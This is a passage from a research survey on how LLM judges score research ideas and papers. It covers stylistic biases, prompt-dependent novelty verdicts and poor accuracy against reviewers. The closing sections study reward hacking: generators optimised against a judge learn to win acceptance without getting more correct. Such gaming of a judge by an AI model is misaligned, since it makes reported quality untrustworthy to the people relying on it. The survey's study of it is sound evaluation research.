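|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.55 / 3.62 / 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.68 / 4.58 / 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 5.29 / 4.74 / 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.12 / 7.24 / 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.02 / 8.02 / 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.28 / 6.12 / 5.34 |

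Every judge preferred the confident versions, by ratios from 1.3 to 7.0. These ratios exaggerate the effect because they leave out ties, and the average difference was under one point for every judge. But a small difference can change whether a paper is accepted. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version and rejected the hedged one for 21.0% of the papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%. Its average scores for the two styles fell on either side of the threshold. Gemma 3 preferred the confident versions nearly as strongly, but its decision almost never changed because it scored nearly everything well above 4.5.

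All six judges scored the hedged versions below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. The judges mostly penalised doubt and gave little extra credit for certainty. One reason is that the originals contained little hedging. They had 1.5 hedging words per thousand, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 13.6 in the hedged versions, so the hedged style was much further from normal academic writing.

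Rewriting also affected scores apart from the change in confidence. Gemini's average fell by 0.55 points between the original and the confident version, more than twice the difference between the confident and hedged versions. The rewrites may also have changed the content slightly. In one example from Macharla Vasu and colleagues, the requirement that a rewrite "should preserve" the scientific content became, in the confident version, a claim that it "preserves" the content. A reviewer could fairly give more credit for achieving this than for requiring it.

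They also tried to separate the effects of hedges and boosters (words such as "clearly" and "certainly") by editing the rewritten papers with dictionaries and simple rules. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three judges they tested, but so did adding boosters to the hedged versions. Some of the penalty in these follow-up tests may therefore come from clumsy insertions such as "clearly may", which few careful authors would write. The main comparison doesn't have this problem because Claude Opus 5 wrote both versions.

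Confident wording changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores more than any other judge's, yet its scores for the original papers were the closest to the human reviewers' average. By the measure that Macharla Vasu and colleagues used, they were closer (0.882) than individual human reviewers' scores (0.835). A judge that agrees with people on ordinary papers may therefore still score unreliably when the style changes, which matters if developers choose a training judge for its agreement with experts.

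An LLM judge can penalize an answer heavily for expressing doubt, even when the answer is correct. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to factual answers and gave the judges a reference answer to check them against. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of the correct answers in their neutral form, but only 47.8% when they expressed uncertainty. The larger Llama 3 70B's acceptance rate fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Confident phrases also lowered acceptance slightly, while human judges ignored both kinds of phrase.

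A generator trained on judges like these would learn to stop admitting doubt. That would make research plans less useful, because readers need to know which step is likely to fail. The evidence is only indirect for research questions, since none of these experiments tested them. Questions also leave little room for hedging.

### Long words and famous names

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, compared ChatGPT's scores for 99,277 journal articles with the length and reading difficulty of their abstracts. In many fields, both were more strongly associated with higher scores from ChatGPT than with higher scores from experts. In a sample of 500 clinical medicine articles, for example, reading difficulty correlated at 0.33 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.12 with an expert's.

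The gap probably overstates the difference between ChatGPT and people. The expert scores in that sample are Thelwall's own estimates, and for most of the other articles the study had only the average score of the department that submitted them. ChatGPT's scores were averages over three models and several runs. Averaging reduces random error, which makes any real correlation look stronger. Kousha and Thelwall also note that they did not test cause and effect, and complicated research may need complicated sentences.

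Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested the effect of vocabulary directly with a second pair of rewrites. One version used the wider, more sophisticated vocabulary typical of native English writers, and the other used the plainer range typical of non-native writers. Neither contained grammatical errors. None of the six judges showed a significant preference in its overall score. Four rated the native-style versions as clearer, and clarity is the criterion that vocabulary can reasonably affect. The rewrites changed reading difficulty only slightly, so judges might still respond to heavier jargon, but this result makes a strong general preference for long words less likely.

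The effect of author and institution names is better documented. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that model reviewers favoured papers from highly ranked institutions and papers by authors who were senior or had more publications, although in a few cases they overcompensated. Evaluators can easily remove this bias by hiding the names. None of these studies varied citations or numbers on their own, so we don't know whether an impressive statistic or a reference to a famous system raises a question's score.

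### Rewriting whole research ideas

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to research questions. A DeepSeek model wrote 15 variants of each of 600 ideas from conference papers. Some variants changed only the style, by making the idea wordier, more confident or more visionary, or by putting more emphasis on its novelty or applications. Others changed the content, by removing the supporting substance, introducing a logical flaw, or adding useful detail. Two annotators checked 320 pairs and found that 93.1% had kept the original substance where they should have.

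Their measure of style sensitivity is the average size of the difference between a restyled idea's score and an ordinary paraphrase's:

style sensitivity = average of |score(restyled) − score(paraphrase)|

Ji and colleagues' published formula also subtracts a plain version's score from both terms, but this cancels out. The average difference across four general-purpose judges and five criteria was 0.566 points. The difference was largest for clarity, at 1.185, which is partly legitimate because a wordier text can be less clear. The 0.702 difference for feasibility is harder to justify, since a confident tone doesn't make an experiment easier to run.

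The measure ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether judges reward boasts about novelty or punish them. It also counts random variation as sensitivity. If a judge's scores for identical text vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, two scores will differ by 0.56 on average (2 × 0.5/√π), even if the judge has no bias. Some of the 0.566 may be this noise.

In comparisons that set style against substance, a sound idea in plain language scored higher than a weak one in persuasive language an average of 55.4% of the time. The remaining cases include ties as well as wins for the weak idea. The rate varied widely between judges. With no background literature to consult, Qwen3.5-4B scored the sound idea higher 94% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 1% of the time. The claim that model judges reward style is therefore too broad, because some small judges fail this test almost completely while others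 of similar size pass it.

Restyling also changed which ideas would be selected, altering 4.6% of the membership of the top five and 15.9% of the top thirty. A system that funds only its highest-rated ideas could therefore drop some because of their wording.

### Machine-written prose

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score text from its own model or model family above equally good text from other models. It is hard to isolate because two models given the same prompt usually write different content. Soumik compared answers from Gemini and Claude and found that judges did not consistently favor their own family, but acknowledged that the answers may have differed in accuracy or completeness. In RQ-Bench, Gemini mostly chose GPT-5.5's questions over references that Gemini itself had phrased.

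Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the original conference papers slightly higher than Claude Opus 5's confident rewrites of them. This is only weak evidence against Sonnet having a bias toward prose from its own model family, because about 80% of the sentences in the rewrites were unchanged.

There is more support for a general preference for machine-written work. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that three model reviewers gave higher scores to machine-written papers than to matched human ones. To check whether the scores were deserved, two annotators judged the 15 pairs in which the machine-written paper had the largest lead. They preferred the human paper in 17 of their 30 verdicts and the machine-written one in 10. Chance could produce that split fairly often, and the reviewers were most likely to have made mistakes on the pairs with the largest leads. The check still suggests that the machine-written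 papers didn't deserve such large leads, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers were responding to the prose or to something in the research.

In training, switching to a judge from another model family removes a preference for one family's writing, but not a preference that all the families share.

### Fashionable topics

Researchers can't isolate a judge's preference for fashionable topics by rewriting a text, because the topic is part of the content. They have to compare different pieces of work, which requires an independent measure of each one's quality.

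Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, had two models score the research quality of 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals. The table shows how often some words appeared in the titles and abstracts of articles that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored above and below the median.

| Word | Higher-scoring half | Lower-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| virus | 8.7% | 3.2% |
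| gene | 13.6% | 7.4% |
| novel | 12.0% | 6.1% |
| patients | 24.1% | 30.7% |
| questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| students | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Similar differences appeared within individual journals, so differences in quality between journals do not fully explain them. But Thelwall had no expert scores for these articles, and notes that human assessors have also tended to give lower scores to research on patients, surveys and education. Articles that call themselves "novel" may well be more novel.

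Google's Gemma 3 27B had mostly similar preferences, but it gave relatively higher scores to machine learning, while GPT-OSS-120B gave relatively higher scores to research on viruses. Because the two models' scores for the same articles differ systematically, at least one model must have a topic bias. Articles about Covid-19 and health were among the lowest-scoring groups, even though the articles appeared between 2020 and 2023, when few topics attracted more attention than Covid-19, so the models were not simply rewarding fashionable topics. They seem to have favoured molecular biology over research on people, which is closer to academic prestige than to popularity.

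*PeerCheck* (2026) compared comments from human and model reviewers and found that the models paid more attention to emerging subjects such as in-context learning (a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt). This only hints that fashionable topics raise a model's scores, because a reviewer can discuss a subject at length without scoring it more highly.

There is better evidence that generators favour certain subjects. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan gave models the earlier papers behind 11,683 published ideas and compared the models' proposals with the published ideas. Depending on the model, 47.1% to 64.2% of the proposals bridged existing lines of work, compared with 12.1% of the human ideas. For one small model, turning on extended reasoning raised the share from 49.7% to 71.1%. Two models examined more closely wrote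 two thirds of the ideas in that comparison but produced most of the mentions of some popular technical terms, including 95.0% of those of "multi-omics integration" (combining several kinds of biological data) and 90.2% of those of in-context learning.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan did not test whether judges reward these subjects, and there is little direct evidence either way. Selection by judges would strengthen generators' existing tendency toward these subjects if judges reward them, but might correct it if they don't.

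A judge that consistently favours popular topics may be right, depending on what it is meant to predict. Suppose papers on a busy topic receive 40 citations on average and equally careful papers on a quiet topic receive 20. A judge that forecasts 40 and 20 is accurate, while one that forecasts 80 and 20 is biased towards the busy topic. Correcting that bias would not fix the problem with the citation-trained judge of Tong and colleagues, because a system could still raise its score by switching to the busy topic even if the forecasts were accurate.

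A judge trained to predict citations could also learn to reward length and complexity, because both help it do so. Kousha and Thelwall review earlier studies, one covering 4.3 million papers, in which longer and more complex abstracts tended to receive more citations.

### Corrections and what they cost

A word limit is the easiest correction for length, but a generator can still use all the words it is allowed. Evaluators can also adjust verdicts afterwards for differences in length, as in the length-controlled win rates that Dubois and colleagues proposed in 2024. But an adjustment that treats all extra words alike would also penalize the more complete version of the context question, whose extra words define success.

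Another approach is to rewrite every candidate in the same plain style before judging. Soumik recommends this for formatting. Ji and colleagues used plain versions only as a point of comparison, but their annotators found that 95.0% of 40 sampled versions had kept their substance, so the method looks feasible. It requires an extra model call per candidate and damages a few ideas. The rewriting model might also sharpen a vague question, which would give the question's author credit for the model's work.

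Telling a judge to watch for style can backfire. When Ji and colleagues told Qwen3.5-4B to consider stylistic influence before scoring, its style sensitivity rose from 0.639 to 0.746, and it became worse at recognising stronger content. They had more success with a small separate model, trained on 2,000 examples, that identifies an idea's style and warns the judge. The table gives averages over their three settings, which supplied different amounts of background literature.

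| Judge | Style sensitivity: alone → with warning | Stronger content recognised: alone → with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 80% → 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 14% → 57% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 46% → 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 62% → 69% |

All four judges became better at recognising substance, but the two larger ones also became more sensitive to style. Before the correction, they may have given many variants nearly the same score, which would count as low sensitivity to style but also as poor recognition of substance. The small model also learned from labelled examples of particular styles, so a generator under training could find a style missing from those examples.

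In Soumik's tests, adding a five-criterion rubric alone changed the judges' agreement with people on 400 chat comparisons by only −1.0 to +2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was significant. Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 more, raising its agreement from 58.0% to 65.2% and reducing its bias towards formatted text from 0.68 to 0.49. The best method combined a rubric with written reasoning, ran each comparison twice with the order reversed, and declared a tie if the verdicts differed. It raised Claude's agreement to 69.5% but needed twice as many calls.

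The same method lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5% on 200 harder pairs, in which the worse answer was superficially appealing. Accuracy fell partly because the rule about ties discarded correct verdicts. The harder pairs resemble judge gaming more closely than ordinary chat comparisons do. No method tested reduced the bias towards padding in every judge.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the judge more evidence instead of correcting for style. It compared 26 pairs of ideas, each consisting of a version developed by human authors and a model's quick rewrite of the same starting point. A model judging novelty from the text alone preferred the human version by 19 to 3. A second judge, which searched the earlier literature for each claim of novelty, preferred it by only 13 to 9. The judges disagreed on four of the pairs that both decided, and in all four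 the second judge preferred the rewrite. This suggests that some of the human versions' lead came from how they read, so attractive wording can help human ideas as well as machine-written ones. However, four cases are too few to rule out chance, and the shift doesn't establish which verdicts were right. The method also requires a literature search for every claim in every candidate, so a training run with thousands of candidates would need thousands of searches.

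## How accurate and stable novelty verdicts are

Rewording either an idea or the judge's instructions can change the idea's score. Sternlicht and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same 154 pairs of research ideas under several prompts. In each pair, one idea came from a conference paper whose reviewers had praised its originality, and a language model had generated the other. When GPT-5.4 was told that conference reviewers had judged one idea novel and the other not, and was asked to identify the one "judged as novel", it chose the human idea in 93.5% of pairs. When it was asked which idea was novel, with no mention of reviewers, it chose the human idea in 40.9%.

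This drop of 52.6 percentage points happened before anyone had optimised a system against the judge. If developers had trained a generator on GPT-5.4's verdicts, it would have been rewarded for very different outputs depending on which of two reasonable prompts they used.

### The same pairs, different answers

GPT-5.4 judged each pair six times under each prompt, with each idea listed first three times. The idea it chose more often won, and an even split counted as a tie. The table shows counts calculated from the published percentages.

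| What the prompt asked | Human idea won | Tie | Generated idea won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers judged one idea novel and the other not: which one? | 144 | 4 | 6 |
| Which idea is novel? | 63 | 15 | 76 |
| Reviewers judged one idea more novel: which one? | 92 | 9 | 53 |
| Which idea is more novel, by a list of criteria? | 120 | 8 | 26 |

Removing the reviewers reduced the human ideas' wins by 81, from 144 to 63. In total, 86 verdicts (55.8%) changed, so at most two can have turned a loss or a tie into a win for the human idea. Random variation would have produced changes in both directions, so the prompt must have shifted the judge's preference.

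This shows that GPT-5.4's verdicts are unstable, whichever ideas were really more novel. If it picks different winners for the same pair, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. If the generated ideas had been the more novel ones, GPT-5.4's accuracy would have been 4% when the prompt mentioned the reviewers and 49% when it didn't, but the two prompts would still have disagreed about the same 86 pairs.

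Predicting what reviewers thought isn't the same as judging novelty, but developers use both kinds of question to measure novelty. Mentioning reviewers can't explain the whole effect, because the human idea won only 92 times when the prompt stated that reviewers had found one idea *more* novel.

The most accurate prompt may also have succeeded for the wrong reason, by leading GPT-5.4 to look for the idea that resembled a real conference paper. When both ideas in a pair came from human papers, removing the sentence about reviewers changed GPT-5.4's accuracy by only about 7 points, so the sentence mainly affected how it treated generated ideas. Sternlicht and colleagues tried to rule out differences in style by rewriting every idea as a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism. The gap between the prompts grew: accuracy was 90.3% with the sentence and 22.1% without it. Prose style is therefore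 an unlikely explanation, but an idea's content can also reveal that somebody has already worked on it.

### Where the labels came from

Measuring accuracy, unlike measuring instability, requires correct labels. Sternlicht and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to extract the passages in ICLR 2026 reviews that affirmed or disputed a submission's originality. They labelled a paper novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the paper was accepted with ratings in the top tenth of its area. They labelled papers with the opposite profile less novel. A doctoral student checked 50 of the extracted passages and agreed with the model's classification of 47.

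Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that each generated idea was less novel than the highly rated human idea it was compared with, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the generated ideas from only the name of a research area. Nobody labelled the generated ideas individually.

In their check of this assumption, a professor chose the human idea in all 30 pairs. This is more informative than the sample size suggests, because the sample included all 21 pairs that Opus 4.6, the most accurate judge, had failed to get right under the standard prompt. If the professor was right, mistaken labels explain none of those failures. The professor also judged none of the 30 generated ideas novel, and dismissed one about cause and effect between sound, images and language as a "generic shallow combination" of old techniques. However, all of these judgments are one person's opinion.

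### A definition that favours generated ideas

The standard prompt defines novelty as introducing new concepts, combining existing ones in a non-trivial way, or extending them to unexplored problems. It also includes three warnings against crediting haphazard combinations of common methods, crediting what an idea could become if formulated differently, and assuming that a new method is more novel than a new analysis. Sternlicht and colleagues tested the effect of deleting only the warnings and of deleting both the warnings and the definition. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a tie counted as half right.

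| Judge | Two human ideas, standard prompt | Human v generated, standard prompt | Warnings deleted | Warnings and definition deleted | "Which is novel?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.2 | 57.1 | 44.5 | 52.3 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.5 | 72.1 | 58.8 | 69.5 | 77.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8 | 88.0 | 83.1 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.0 | 66.6 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.4 | 77.3 | 68.5 | 77.3 | 78.2 |
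| GPT-5.4 | 85.4 | 80.5 | 70.1 | 81.2 | 45.8 |

Deleting the warnings lowered every judge's accuracy at comparing human and generated ideas by 5 to 13 points, but had little effect on most judges when both ideas were human. Deleting the definition too restored much of the lost accuracy, so a definition without warnings was worse than no definition. A judge told to credit combinations of existing methods will find many in generated ideas, which Chen, Zhao and Cohan found mostly connect existing lines of work. But all three warnings were deleted together, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from deleting the warning against trivial combinations.

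The same deletion *helped* three of the six judges when they assessed one idea at a time. One of them, GPT-5.4, had been rejecting too many novel ideas, so a looser standard reduced that error. A prompt that corrects one judge's error can therefore make another's worse.

The judges were right on 80% to 87% of the pairs of human ideas. But each pair matched a highly rated paper with one of the year's worst submissions, so a judge could get many of them right by recognising general quality. All six models are also older than today's best, because Sternlicht and colleagues chose models trained before the submission deadline to keep the papers out of their training data.

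Measured accuracy also depends on how ties are counted. On pairs of human ideas, leaving out the reviewers lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by 21 points if a tie counts as a failure, but its outright errors fell from 16 to 10 while its ties rose from 17 to 55. It had become indecisive, whereas GPT-5.4 had reversed its preference on the generated ideas. Sonnet 4.5 was the least consistent judge. When asked only once in each order, it contradicted itself on 53.9% of the human and generated pairs, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

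### Comparing two idea generators

Researchers often use a novelty judge to decide which of two systems has better ideas. Sternlicht and colleagues had all six judges compare ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 with those from the weaker Sonnet 4.5, and ideas from GPT-5.4 with those from GPT-5.1. No one knew which system's ideas were more novel, so the researchers measured only how often changing the prompt changed the verdict. On average, this happened in a quarter to a third of cases.

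Some of the overall results changed too. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Opus 4.5's ideas won 38.3% of pairs under the standard prompt and 66.9% under the prompt saying that reviewers had judged one idea novel. The choice of prompt could therefore change which system a paper reports as ahead. Ties exaggerate the difference, because Sonnet 4.5 often returns them and they don't count as wins for Opus 4.5.

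The GPT judges were much steadier overall. When GPT-5.4 compared its own ideas with GPT-5.1's, its own won between 63.6% and 64.9% of comparisons under all four prompts. Individual verdicts changed, but the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. The win rate is therefore reproducible, but it would be just as steady if GPT-5.4 consistently favoured its own ideas.

### Scores that bunch in the middle

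A judge that scores ideas one at a time can avoid distinguishing between them by giving nearly all of them a middling score. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) tested for this with RINoBench, a collection of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still gave numerical scores for novelty. They kept only papers whose novelty scores differed by at most one point, and converted the average scores to a scale from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative and novel"). Each judge received a summary of the idea, the abstracts of related papers (about 25 on average), and a description of what each score means.

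Seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, scored 277 test ideas, mostly giving them a 3 or 4. No model identified any of the 15 ideas that reviewers had put in the lowest category.

Schopf and Färber measure accuracy mainly by macro-F1. For each category, P is the share of the judge's verdicts in that category that are right, and R is the share of the ideas belonging there that the judge finds:

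F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the five categories, so the 15 ideas in the rarest category count as much as the 87 in the most common. GPT-5 had the best macro-F1, 17.2 out of 100, which is lower than the 18.5 or so expected from choosing a category at random.

Macro-F1 penalizes a judge that avoids extreme scores. A judge that gave a 3 to every idea in the lower three categories and a 4 to every idea in the upper two would separate the two groups perfectly but score only 30.5. But the models also did poorly on other measures. Their scores were off by 0.93 to 1.04 points on average, while giving every idea a 3 would be off by only 0.86. Llama 3.3 70B scored 45.0 in category 4, almost the same as if it had given every idea a 4 (45.3).

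The models' written reasons looked much better. By Schopf and Färber's measure, they covered 75% to 90% of the points in the reviewers' explanations, and they seldom invented facts. The measure is generous because it can count the same point more than once. It divides the number of model arguments that match the reviewers' by the number of arguments the reviewers made, so if reviewers made two points and a model restated one of them in two ways, the model would get full marks. Another model, GPT-4.1, decided which arguments matched, and the reviewers' explanation was a model's summary of several reviews.

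Still, the gap between reasons and scores is plausible. A judge given an idea and 25 abstracts can easily list what they share and where they differ, but the list doesn't settle the harder question of whether the differences amount to a minor variation or a new direction.

Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, found the same bunching in newer models. GPT-5.4 scored 15.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17.1, and neither correctly identified a single idea in the lowest or highest category. The researchers suspected that models form a better judgement while reasoning than they express in the final score. To test this, they had open models reason about an idea, recorded their internal activations at the end of the reasoning, and trained a simple classifier to predict the reviewers' score from those activations. This raised macro-F1 to between 20.0 and 25.2, on average 22.3%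 above the best competing method for each model.

This is a real improvement, but from a very low level, and it doesn't show that the models had reached the right answer without stating it. The classifier learned from 1,104 ideas with known scores, which a prompted model never sees. It also did nearly as well with activations from the very start of the reasoning, averaging 20.0 over the nine models, compared with 22.3 at the end. Most of the information it used was therefore available before the model had worked through any arguments.

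### Ordinary pairs instead of extremes

Xin and colleagues tested judges on closer comparisons in IdeaRewardBench. One part pairs accepted and rejected papers from the same conference and research area whose average review scores differ by at least half a point. Another pairs papers on similar topics where one gathered citations at least twice as fast as the other. A model turned each paper into a proposal without results. The remaining pairs include machine-written ideas, and two experts chose the better idea in each pair. The labels for the better idea reflect overall quality and impact as well as novelty.

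The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of some of the 23 existing judges and of Xin and colleagues' own reward model, IdeaReward.

| Judge | Accepted v rejected | More v less cited | Human v model idea | Two model ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, prompted | 62.8 | 57.6 | 81 | 91 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 58.0 | 58.8 | 79 | 82 |
| Citation-trained judge of Tong and colleagues | 51.6 | 60.6 | 20 | 52 |
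| PairRM, a general reward model | 50.3 | 43.7 | 12 | 78 |
| IdeaReward, Llama version | 67.3 | 70.3 | 100 | 91 |
| IdeaReward, Qwen version | 67.8 | 72.4 | 98 | 94 |

No existing judge was more than 62.8% accurate against peer review or 60.6% against citations. People who ranked a sample of the same proposals agreed with the labels on 88% of the review pairs and 84% of the citation pairs, so perfect accuracy isn't a realistic standard. The existing judges were still much closer to guessing than to human accuracy.

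The citation-trained judge was the best existing judge at predicting citations, but its accuracy on peer review was close to chance. Even on citations, it was far less accurate than on its creators' own test. The pairs here are closer in topic than in that test, and the judge was trained on real abstracts instead of rewritten proposals.

The eight general reward models, which people normally use to score chat answers, did worst on the 50 pairs of human and model ideas, with accuracy from 8% to 41%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so most of these models must reward something in the machine-written proposals that experts didn't value. PairRM picked the better of two model ideas 78% of the time but agreed with the experts on only 12% of the pairs that included a human idea.

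### Does IdeaReward recognise machine-written ideas?

IdeaReward scored 98% to 100% on the same pairs, but it may have learned to detect where an idea came from instead of judging its quality. Its training data included 826 pairs in which the human idea was always the winner, because Xin and colleagues assumed that it was better. If the experts preferred the human idea in nearly all 50 test pairs, detecting the source would be enough for a nearly perfect score.

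A model also wrote the proposals based on human papers, so detection would have to rely on more than prose style. But those proposals come from finished projects, and some contain signs of this. One plans to exclude part of a training dataset because of spurious correlations, which people usually discover by working with the data. For the same research question, the proposal not based on a human paper names two standard datasets but doesn't mention their flaws. Even a crude rule that picks the proposal mentioning more competing methods gets 69% of the expert-labelled pairs right.

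Xin and colleagues tested whether IdeaReward simply favors human ideas, using 60 pairs that reversed the usual preference for the human idea. Each pair matched a weak human idea, from a paper with no citations or very poor reviews, with a machine-written idea that they had checked and found better. A judge that always chose the human idea would score 0%. The two versions of IdeaReward scored 71.6% and 76.7%, so they do respond to quality.

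Recognizing an idea's source probably helps the judges. IdeaReward was right 98% to 100% of the time when the source usually pointed to the better idea, 91% to 94% when both ideas were machine-written, and 72% to 77% when the source pointed to the worse one. A judge with some skill and a bias towards human work would show this pattern, but the pairs also differ in other ways, so the size of the bias is uncertain. IdeaReward's accuracy of 67% to 72% on pairs of human papers is a better guide to its skill, because it can't use the source to choose between them.

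### Looking up earlier work

Giving judges related literature can make their novelty verdicts more accurate, but the gain depends on the model. Sternlicht and colleagues supplied five abstracts for each idea, found with queries about its main contributions. On pairs of human and generated ideas, accuracy rose by 10.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, counting ties as half correct. For the other four judges, the change ranged from −4.2 to +0.3 points.

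They examined ten cases in which the abstracts had turned a correct verdict from GPT-5.4 into a wrong one. Some involved good ideas that combined known elements. Without the abstracts, GPT-5.4 classified one mathematical method as a new synthesis of familiar elements, as the reviewers did. When given an abstract for each element, it labelled the method a direct combination and rejected it.

Other errors went the opposite way. GPT-5.4 had correctly dismissed a generated proposal called "ChemoSense", which linked taste and smell to images, language and molecular structure, as a broad mixture of known components. Then it read five abstracts, found that none covered the whole mixture, and declared the idea novel. An idea's absence from five abstracts doesn't prove that it is new. The prompt made this mistake more likely by asking for novelty relative to the supplied papers. Sternlicht and colleagues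 selected these ten cases from the failures, so the cases show how retrieval can do harm but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

More searching didn't solve the problem. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited web searches and the highest reasoning setting, reached a macro-F1 of 78. That was about 11 points below Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, at ten times the cost. GPT-5.6 Sol was not also tested without searches, so it is unclear whether searching helped it. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help either. Reducing it from high to low lowered the judges' macro-F1 by at most seven points, and raised GPT-5.4's by about six when it judged ideas one at a time.

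Two novelty checkers that run their own searches also did worse than a plain prompt. Running on Opus 4.6, the agent from AI Scientist, a system for automating research, cost about $80 to judge roughly 300 ideas. A plain prompt with low reasoning cost about $2.50 and was more accurate. When the checkers ran on GPT-5.4, the AI Scientist agent rejected most ideas, while the other accepted most of them.

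Xin and colleagues gave search-based judges a task that should have been easier. They took 50 ideas from papers published between January and October 2025, removed the method names, and tested whether the judges would recognise that the ideas were already published. The judges could search papers up to August 2026, a range that included the originals.

| Judge | Found the original paper | Rated the published idea novel |
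|---|---|---|
| ARIS (web search) | 48% | 42% |
| Intern-Atlas (database of linked papers) | 80% | 100% |

A third system, InnoEval, also searched the web, but it found the original for only 14% of the ideas. Intern-Atlas had the strangest result. It usually found the paper but still rated the idea novel, possibly because many novelty judges imitate peer review, where reviewers should ignore the authors' own preprint. Sternlicht and colleagues explicitly told their judge, which could search, to do this. That instruction makes sense for judging a submitted paper, but it could let a generator get a top novelty score by rewording someone else's published work.

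### What an accuracy near 60% allows

A judge that is right 60% of the time can still show which of two systems is better, given enough comparisons. Suppose system A has the better idea in 70% of pairs. The judge will choose A's idea in 54% of them:

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so 54% could easily be chance. With 1,000 pairs, it is about three points, and A's lead becomes clear, although 54% greatly understates it.

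Making more comparisons helps only if the judge's errors are unrelated to which system wrote the idea. PairRM's errors clearly were related to it, and so were those of the model judges in RQ-Bench, if the experts there were right. More comparisons would have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

A judge with 60% accuracy gets two pairs in five wrong. Five independent judges with that accuracy would reach 68% by majority vote, but repeated calls to one model share most of their errors, so asking the same judge again helps little. Sternlicht and colleagues found that cutting the calls from six per pair to two lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 points, with ties counted as half correct.

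Some of the accuracies near 60% are low partly because the judge often ties. In IdeaRewardBench, models that give whole-number ratings frequently rated both ideas the same in more than 40% of pairs, and each tie counts as half a point. A judge that tied on 40% of pairs and scored 62.8% overall would have been right on 71% of the rest. Its verdicts would be more trustworthy than the overall figure suggests, but it would leave many pairs undecided.

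Picking the best idea from a larger group is harder still. When Xin and colleagues asked judges to pick the best of four ideas, the best existing judge chose the one with the strongest reviews 36.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. IdeaReward did so about 42% of the time. Most judges could separate the very worst submissions from ordinary rejected ones, but they ranked the better ideas poorly. A research group could reasonably use such a judge to discard the weakest proposals, but not to decide which of the rest to pursue.

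## What happens to real quality when a system is optimised against a judge

A judge that is right 60% of the time still favours the better ideas on average, so a system optimised against it could improve. It could also learn to produce the kinds of idea that the judge overrates.

Researchers first measured the trade-off between a judge's score and real quality with reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model as a stand-in for true quality and optimised against other reward models trained to imitate it. The imitations' scores kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose and then fell. So even within one training run, whether optimisation raises quality depends on when it stops.

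*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias and random noise. Best-of-N selection is vulnerable to both kinds of error, because the winner may have scored highest because of bias or luck. Training is mainly vulnerable to bias. Random noise largely cancels out over thousands of examples, but a bias rewards the same habit every time, so a generator can learn it.

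### A task where the truth is known

In the 2022 experiments, true quality was still a model's score. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) instead used school mathematics, where every problem has a known answer. In each of two rounds, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote four answers to each of 128 practice problems and judged them itself, without seeing the correct answers. Training then made it more likely to write answers like the ones it had accepted. Zhou tested the trained model on 1,319 new problems and checked every final answer against the correct one, which the judge never saw.

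Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate (the share of answers it accepted) rose from 0.72 to 0.94. The model's accuracy in mathematics did not improve: it was 0.209 before training and 0.202 after.

When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones and kept everything else the same, the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed and accuracy rose by about 0.03, which shows that the training method did not cause the problem. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average after training than before, so the model was not padding its answers and a word limit would not have helped.

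Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low, by making it answer in a short format that suppressed its reasoning, so that there would be plenty of wrong answers for the judge to accept. A model of the same size that could reason in writing got 84% right on a harder version of the problems.

### How large the gap can get

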